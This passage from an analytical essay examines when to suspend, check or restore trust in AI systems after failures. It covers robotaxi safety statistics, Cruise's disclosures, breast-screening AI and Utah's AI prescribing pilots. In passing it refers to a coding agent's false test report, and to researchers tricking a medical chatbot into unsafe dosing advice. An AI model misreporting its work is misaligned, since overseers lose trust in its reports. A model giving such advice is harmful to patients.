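*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026. Even with no deaths, that would be slightly too few miles to show statistically that its death rate is lower than the national rate. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes fast rural roads where few taxis drive.

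Many good fleets would also fail a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance of passing, and a fleet with a fifth of the human rate would have a 55 percent chance. If a regulator kept those fleets off the road, more people might die in crashes with human drivers.

Confirming on the road that a rare fault is gone takes just as long. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision like the one in October, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that the repair had reduced this rate, the company would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without another such collision.

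Cruise reported that it had a remedy before it had such a record. It installed the new software in its supervised test fleet and said that a car running it would have stayed where it was on 2 October. That is useful evidence about one crash, but weaker evidence about how the software would respond to a pedestrian lying at a different angle, or whether it would now keep a car still when it ought to move.

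### What smaller crashes can show

Less serious crashes happen far more often than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

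Waymo's own figures are more favourable. The company says its cars have had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, so they need not match.

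At these crash rates, a regulator could get useful evidence about the safety of a new software version within a week. Human drivers would have about eight crashes over two million miles. If the new version had three or fewer over the same distance, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that it crashed less often than people do. A version as good as the one in the insurers' study would have about a three in four chance of passing this test, and if it narrowly failed, another week of driving would probably be enough to show whether it was safer than human drivers.

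Counting small crashes has two weaknesses as a substitute for counting deaths. A car may be good at avoiding minor collisions but bad at handling the rare situations that kill people. In the San Francisco pullover, for example, the software went wrong only after a crash, in circumstances that ordinary driving hardly ever produces. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that causes no crashes for a long time, as when the cars passed school buses.

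Regulators therefore also need to count particular kinds of dangerous behaviour. For school buses, the most useful figure would be violations per hundred stopped buses a fleet encounters, since a fleet that encounters more buses has more chances to pass them illegally. After the Cruise crash, NHTSA required Cruise to report the traffic violations the company observed as well as those for which police had issued citations. Citations alone may miss some violations, because illegally passing a bus without a camera may not lead to one.

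An average can also hide weaker results in some places. In the insurers' study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A city deciding whether to readmit a fleet should give most weight to results from streets like its own.

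### One driver in three thousand cars

A fault in one driverless taxi is likely to be in every taxi running the same software. One car's dangerous driving can therefore be a reason to suspend the whole fleet, although nobody suspends other people's licences because of one dangerous driver. Both recall reports give the share of systems with the defect as 100 percent. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after an incident in Atlanta, it reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing elsewhere.

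The same reasoning applies to good driving. A fleet can drive 275 million miles in a few years, more than any person could in a lifetime, and that record counts as evidence about every car in it. Regulators who count one car's failure against the whole fleet should also count the fleet's safe miles in its favour.

The calculation of miles assumes that the death rate stays the same, but a software update may change it. The faulty Waymo software was current for at most eleven weeks, from its release in August until its replacement began in November. At two million miles a week, that is 22 million miles, or 8 percent of the 275 million required. If every update restarted the count and updates kept coming at that pace, no version would reach 275 million miles.

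There is a good case for clearing the record after an update. If engineers have found the fault, removed it and tested the result, the old failure is weak evidence of what the new software will do. Counting it in full would penalise the developer for code that no longer runs. Clearing the record also removes credit for past safe driving, which the new version may not deserve. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles didn't reveal a fault that first appeared in August.

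One reason to carry the record over is that most of the agent usually stays the same after an update. The old feature for avoiding blocked buses was still in Waymo's cars after the August release, and it caused trouble only because something else had changed. The same engineers also write and test each version. If each repair wiped the record clean, every violation after November 2025 would look like a first offence, which would hide the fact that the repairs weren't working. A developer could also escape a bad record by issuing a trivial update, much as a dishonest seller can open a new account.

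A regulator could compromise by giving old miles less weight after each update, as a reputation system does with a forgetting factor. If each version drives 22 million miles and each update keeps 90 percent of the evidence so far, the weighted total will never exceed 220 million. To reach 275 million, each update would have to keep more than 92 percent. Keeping that much may be fair for a corrected map but is much too generous for a new method of predicting what other drivers will do.

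A single percentage is too crude, and it would be better to ask what the update changed. After a repair to collision detection, the car's record at junctions could still count, but the developer would have to show again how the car behaves after a crash. The old failure should stay on file even when it no longer lowers the score, so that a second failure of the same kind is treated as evidence that the repair didn't work.

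The record should also cover the remote workers who advise the cars, as well as the software, because those workers are part of the service and software updates don't retrain them. In the Austin incident of January 2026, the car stopped correctly, but a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. A regulator that kept records only for software versions would either blame the software for that mistake or have no place to record it.

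### The company's honesty

Regulators should keep a separate record of a company's honesty, because they depend on it when they judge the company's other evidence. Cruise supplied the estimate of how often the fault could recur, the simulations behind that estimate, and the assurance that the repair would have kept the car still. If regulators doubted the company, each of these became weaker evidence, even if the engineering was excellent.

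Cruise's omissions also raised doubts about its earlier crash reports. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the September 2024 settlement, the company stated that it had reviewed those reports and added necessary details to four of them. All four described low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The coding agent's false test report similarly raised doubts about its earlier merges.

A driverless taxi developer can repair its software more easily than its honesty. It can copy a patch to 950 cars and test it in simulation, but it has no comparable test for whether its managers will disclose the next embarrassing crash. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Cruise apologised for "breaching the trust of our regulators". Cruise also replaced its leaders, and federal prosecutors gave it credit because the employees it identified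 as responsible no longer worked there.

Replacing the people in charge, like updating the software, leaves doubt about how much has changed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. New managers can correct bad judgment quickly, but an attitude shared by many employees may persist after the dismissals.

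NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report every 90 days how far its cars had driven, what software it had changed, which traffic laws the cars had broken and how it measured their safety. Regulators could compare some of this with police records and complaints from the public. If Cruise's reports matched these sources for two years, regulators would have a better reason to believe the company than its apology had given them.

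The settlement also bound Cruise's successors, so the company could not escape it by changing its name or owner. A software fault deserves less strict treatment, because once engineers have shown that it is gone, there is little reason to hold it against the new version. But a company that has misled its regulators about one version can mislead them about the next, and the regulators will again have to rely on what it tells them.

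## Medical AI when withholding trust costs lives

When California suspended Cruise's permits, the company's passengers could still take a bus or another taxi. A hospital that stops using a good medical system may have nothing as good to offer, and its doctors will miss diseases in some patients that the system would have found. After a failure, the hospital therefore has to weigh the harm the system might do if it fails again against the harm it would have prevented.

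### What the Swedish trial found

Breast screening provides unusually good figures for this comparison. For *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot cancers.

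| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support raised cancer detection without causing more false alarms and saved radiologists time. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer such cancers to 18 percent more.

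Gommers and colleagues counted cancers, so their results do not show whether AI support prevented any deaths. There are some encouraging signs among the cancers diagnosed between screenings. Fewer were invasive in the AI group (75 against 89), and fewer had grown beyond two centimetres or spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48).

The trial's rates also give a reason for caution. They imply that radiologists detected about 338 cancers at screening with AI support and 262 without it, while doctors diagnosed about 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening had been about to cause symptoms, diagnoses between screenings should have been about 76 lower with AI, but they were only about 11 lower. Chance may explain part of the gap, but many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Finding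 a cancer years early can save a woman's life, but treating one that would never have caused symptoms exposes her to needless surgery. It would take much longer to learn how many lives the extra detections save.

### Suspending the system, keeping it or checking it

Suppose a hospital uses a system like the one in the trial, and the system misses a series of cancers after the hospital installs a new scanner. The vendor supplies a fix but cannot promise it will work.

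On the trial's figures, the hospital would find 805 of every 1,000 cancers with a working system and 738 with two radiologists alone. Suspending the system therefore forgoes 67 detections per 1,000 cancers. Keeping it risks a larger loss if the fault returns. If p is the chance of a recurrence and L is the number of detections per 1,000 cancers that a recurrence would cost, then suspension finds more cancers when

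**p × L > 67**

If the hospital would find only 400 cancers per 1,000 during a recurrence, L is 405. Suspension is then better if the chance of a recurrence exceeds 67/405, or about 17 percent. The table gives this break-even chance for milder faults and worse fallbacks. The figure of 600 for a single overworked radiologist is invented.

| Cancers found per 1,000 if the fault returns | Fallback is two radiologists (738 found) | Fallback is one overworked radiologist (600 found) | No fallback |
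|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 64% | Never worth suspending | Never worth suspending |
| 600 | 33% | Never worth suspending | Never worth suspending |
| 400 | 17% | 51% | Never worth suspending |

When there is no fallback, even a badly faulty system finds more cancers than no screening at all. That column makes the case for keeping the system look slightly stronger than it is, because a false all-clear may lead a woman to ignore a lump, and a false alarm may lead to a needless biopsy.

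The break-even chance of recurrence also depends on how much the system helps. Given the trial's margins of error, the gain could be anywhere from about 6 to 128 detections per 1,000 cancers. With two radiologists as the fallback, the most severe fault in the table would justify suspending the system at a 1.5 percent chance of recurrence if the gain is 6, but only at a 32 percent chance if the gain is 128. The failure is also a reason to doubt that the trial's average gain applies at this hospital, because the new scanner may differ from those in the trial.

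The table assumes that nobody notices a recurrence. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year should find about 128 cancers with a working system, and about 95 if the fault cuts detection to 600 per 1,000 cancers. The shortfall would stand out over a full year, but over three months the hospital would find about 24 cancers instead of 32, which could easily be chance. The hospital would notice the fault sooner if a second radiologist reread a sample of mammograms.

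The length of a suspension matters as much as the decision to suspend. At the same hospital, a year's suspension would lose about 11 detections, or about 29 by the trial's raw counts. A two-week suspension would lose about one at most, and in that time engineers could test the repaired software on the mammograms it had misread and on thousands of older ones with known results. A short suspension to investigate would therefore lose few detections, but the hospital should set an end date to keep it from becoming a long one.

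The hospital could also keep the system and have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial did not test this arrangement, so any figures for it are guesses. Suppose the hospital would find 772 of every 1,000 cancers while the system worked, because wary radiologists would dismiss some of the system's correct warnings, and 700 if the most severe fault returned. It would then find the most cancers by keeping the system without these checks if the chance of recurrence was below about 10 percent, by adding the checks if the chance was between 10 and 47 percent, and by suspending the system if it was higher. Because the middle range is wide, the hospital could choose sensibly with only a rough idea of the risk.

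### How Utah extends trust in stages

A regulator can impose checks before anything has gone wrong and relax them as evidence comes in. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which software prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients answer health questions and photograph their faces, and the software selects from a short list of approved creams and gels. It passes patients who need other kinds of medicine to Nolla's clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

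ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve every prescription. From then until the 500th patient, the software prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a tenth of prescriptions each month, and every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports slightly different checks, with one doctor approving prescriptions at first, daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

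To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between its software and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. If it misses a benchmark, it stays at its current stage. But after a severe adverse event, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software immediately loses its power to prescribe on its own and doctors again review every prescription. The company must report the event within 24 hours. A critical system failure or a data breach has the same result. The state can also end the pilot at any time for any reason.

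Returning the software to full review puts it on probation, as assistive work did for the coding agent. But the state's FAQ does not specify how much good work the software would have to do before it could prescribe alone again. Without such a standard, a cautious official could prolong the probation indefinitely.

The first stage should reveal frequent mistakes. If doctors would disagree with one prescription in ten, the software would have only about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement over 100 prescriptions. Rare harms are much harder to rule out. Even if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that such events affect fewer than about one patient in 167. The same method gave the figure of 275 million miles for driverless taxis.

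Acne treatment is also a low-stakes test. A poor choice of cream usually irritates the skin or wastes a few weeks, and the patient can stop using it. Success would be weak evidence about software that prescribes drugs with dangerous side effects. Utah asks for more evidence where an error would do more harm or be harder to undo. For psychiatric refills, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 prescriptions and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000 before it allows monthly sampling.

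### A pilot that doctors wanted to suspend

Utah has already faced a dispute over suspending a medical AI system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a pilot in which software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions that doctors have already written. It covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. In March 2026, security researchers said they had tricked the underlying system into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They said flaws remained after they had warned Doctronic. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) points out that the researchers tested the company's public chatbot, and that Utah's version has some additional safeguards. The test was a reason to examine the pilot, but it did not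 show that the pilot had harmed anyone.

In a letter that April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported a suspension pending further review, while the American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the state declined to suspend the pilot because doctors were still overseeing the software in the current phase.

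One of the board's objections would apply even if the software made no mistakes. The board wrote that without contact with a doctor, patients might "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". A renewal can match the original prescription perfectly and still replace the appointment at which a doctor would have changed it, a loss that agreement rates do not measure.

The state has since changed two of the pilot's terms, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Originally, Doctronic's software could qualify to send refills straight to pharmacists after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it must complete 250 in each group of medicines to qualify for that group. The old requirement averaged little more than one prescription for each of the 191 drugs, and the software could have met it with blood-pressure pills alone, then sent refills of psychiatric medicines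 straight to pharmacists. The eBay seller john1234 similarly used small sales to earn trust for larger ones.

The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. It gives no reason for either revision, so it may not have been responding to the security test or to any error in the pilot. But the revisions show that a state can remove the tasks where a mistake would be most dangerous or the evidence is weakest, instead of withdrawing the whole system.

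### What patients lose when a system is suspended

The simplest argument for keeping a system that has failed is that doing so may save lives. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed accounts for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle has a commercial interest in the argument, and the figure overstates what refill software could achieve. A prompt renewal would not help people who stop taking a medicine because they cannot afford it or dislike its side effects. If Utah suspended the pilot, many patients would get their refills from a doctor instead, so the lives at risk would be those of patients who went without.

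That number depends on what care patients would get without the software. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, told KSL that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. Software that makes occasional mistakes may be much safer than no treatment for patients who would otherwise wait months for an appointment. Suspending it does little harm if a pharmacist can call a doctor the same afternoon.

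Suspension may also wrong the patients who lose a better option. If two radiologists miss a woman's cancer after her hospital has switched off a system that would have found it, she is worse off because of the hospital's choice, but she will probably never know. If the hospital instead keeps the system after a failure and it then misses a woman's cancer, she can blame the person who decided to keep it. Hospital managers therefore have a personal reason to suspend a system for too long.

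The hospital has a good reply to the claim that it wrongs her. It owes patients the best care it can identify at the time, and after an unexplained failure it may reasonably doubt that the system is still better than its radiologists. That would excuse suspending the system while engineers investigate, but not leaving it off for two years without looking at the results.

### Reasons to withhold the system anyway

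Counting detected cancers does not show whether patients agreed to the risk. Most women who attend screening would want to know if the software helping to read their mammograms had recently missed several cancers. The hospital could tell them and let each woman choose between the software and two radiologists. That choice is real only if the alternative is adequate, since someone who cannot see a doctor for months may accept any software. But suspending the software also exposes patients to a risk without asking them. Respect for consent is therefore a reason to inform patients and offer alternatives, whichever policy the hospital adopts.

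The system's errors may also fall mainly on one group. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cancers occur in women whose scans the software reads badly. Radiologists alone would find 74 of those cancers, but with the software they find only 60. If they still find 805 cancers overall, they find 745 of the other 900, compared with 664 without the software. The larger group gains 81 detections while the smaller group loses 14.

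If the hospital can identify the smaller group, it can have two radiologists read those women's mammograms without the software and keep the benefit for everyone else. Gommers and colleagues found a similar improvement across ages and levels of breast density, but a fault could still affect a group defined by something else. If the hospital cannot identify the group, it has to decide whether 81 additional detections justify 14 additional misses. Someone who thinks a hospital should never make some patients worse off to benefit others would suspend the system, although this would leave more cancers undetected.

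Patients also need someone to hold responsible when a system fails. In Utah's pilots, every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, and companies must insure against harm caused by their AI or set aside money for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm and states that Utah is not endorsing the product.

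These rules are clearer about who pays for harm than about who could have prevented it. In the third stage of Nolla's pilot, a doctor may review only a tenth of the prescriptions, so the doctor named on the rest may never have seen them. The legal position is also unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own requirements, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal review. Unclear accountability is a reason to assign responsibility before use resumes. If the vendor of a repaired system will not accept liability for a repeat failure, the hospital should ask how confident the vendor is in the repair.

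The spread of a missed cancer is irreversible whether software missed it or radiologists missed it while the software was suspended. Utah's rule of testing less where errors are harder to undo accounts for the harm from a wrong answer but not the harm from having no answer. Irreversibility favours withholding a system mainly when patients can safely wait, as most people with acne can. It also matters that a fault can affect every hospital using the software, as it can every taxi in a fleet.

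Finally, a hospital may have almost no evidence about how likely the failure is to recur. Suspending the system until the vendor proves it safe also harms patients, and the hospital can estimate that harm fairly well, so ignorance about recurrence is not enough to justify suspension. The hospital needs to know only whether the chance of recurrence is above or below the break-even point. If the evidence does not settle this, a two-week investigation or a second reader is usually better than an indefinite ban. The case for a longer suspension is strongest when nobody can explain the fault, since engineers cannot then tell whether they have repaired it.

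### Whether there is a duty to trust

Tariverdi (2024), in *Trust from Ethical Point of View*, holds that people have a moral duty to be trustworthy but no duty to trust anyone. Tariverdi regards trustworthiness as part of good character and trusting as a choice that depends on the circumstances, but offers little argument that there is no duty to trust. That claim is plausible when the person who refuses to trust bears the consequences. A woman who does not want software involved in reading her mammogram may be making a poor choice, but she wrongs nobody.

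A hospital manager who refuses the software, by contrast, decides for 20,000 women. Tariverdi considers trust necessary when its benefits to the trusting party outweigh its drawbacks. The manager gains little from the software and may lose their job if it fails again, while the patients bear most of the harm from unnecessary distrust. Tariverdi's test therefore gives the wrong result here, because it considers only the trusting party's interests.

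A hospital's duty to give its patients good care can require it to use medical software if the evidence shows that they would do better with it than without it. The duty also requires the hospital to look at the evidence, so a manager who refuses to read the results of a successful repair fails the patients even if the refusal turns out to be harmless. But the hospital doesn't owe trust to the vendor, or to the software, which distrust cannot wrong if it has no interests. Nor can anyone have a duty to believe that a system is safe when the evidence suggests otherwise.

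*Trust and Cooperation* gives a broader reason to care about third parties. It argues that trust supports cooperation, which produces resources for the whole society, so a loss of trust leaves everyone less able to deal with threats. This argument fits a duty to preserve the conditions for trust better than a general duty to trust. If hospitals kept using a faulty system to maintain public confidence, patients who found out might avoid screening altogether. Hospitals can protect trust better by admitting failures, publishing test results for repaired systems and restoring those that pass.

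### Using a system that nobody trusts

A hospital can reasonably use a system it does not trust if somebody checks the system's work. This is a clearer way to put Tariverdi's claim that monitoring makes trust rational. In the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, two doctors approve each prescription because the state does not yet trust the software to prescribe alone, but patients already benefit from the software.

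Checking software's answers helps only if the checker corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose software gives the right answer 95 percent of the time, and a doctor corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrules 5 percent of its right answers. Together they are right in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 93 percent of cases, so the software would do better alone. The doctor would improve the results only if they wrongly overruled fewer than about 2.6 percent of its right answers. If the software were right only 80 percent of the time, that limit would rise to 12.5 percent. Checking is therefore most valuable just after a failure, when the software may be much less accurate than its record suggests, and may become harmful once the software works well again.

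Early results from Utah's refill pilot suggest that the doctors checking the software make mistakes. ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that doctors agreed with 91 percent of the software's decisions to renew a prescription, and agreement rose to 97 percent after a second doctor's review. The second review therefore settled about two thirds of the disagreements in the software's favour. The first doctors may have been too strict, or the second may have deferred to the software. Nobody can tell which from the percentages alone, so a hospital should record what happened to the patients in disputed cases. The report mentions no safety incidents.

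The software can also do part of the checking by referring some cases to doctors instead of deciding them itself. In the same pilot it referred 28 percent of cases, for reasons such as missing laboratory tests, and doctors considered 69 percent of those referrals appropriate. The rest took up doctors' time, but that may be acceptable while trust is low. Utah writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer patients.

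A second radiologist can read a mammogram before the hospital sends the woman her result, so checking takes staff time but seldom harms her. In an emergency, a delay of minutes could do more damage than the software's errors. A hospital that distrusts emergency software could run it in the background for some months while doctors make the decisions, then compare what the software would have done with what happened to the patients. Patients would not benefit from the software in the meantime, so this suits a hospital whose doctors already do the task reasonably well.
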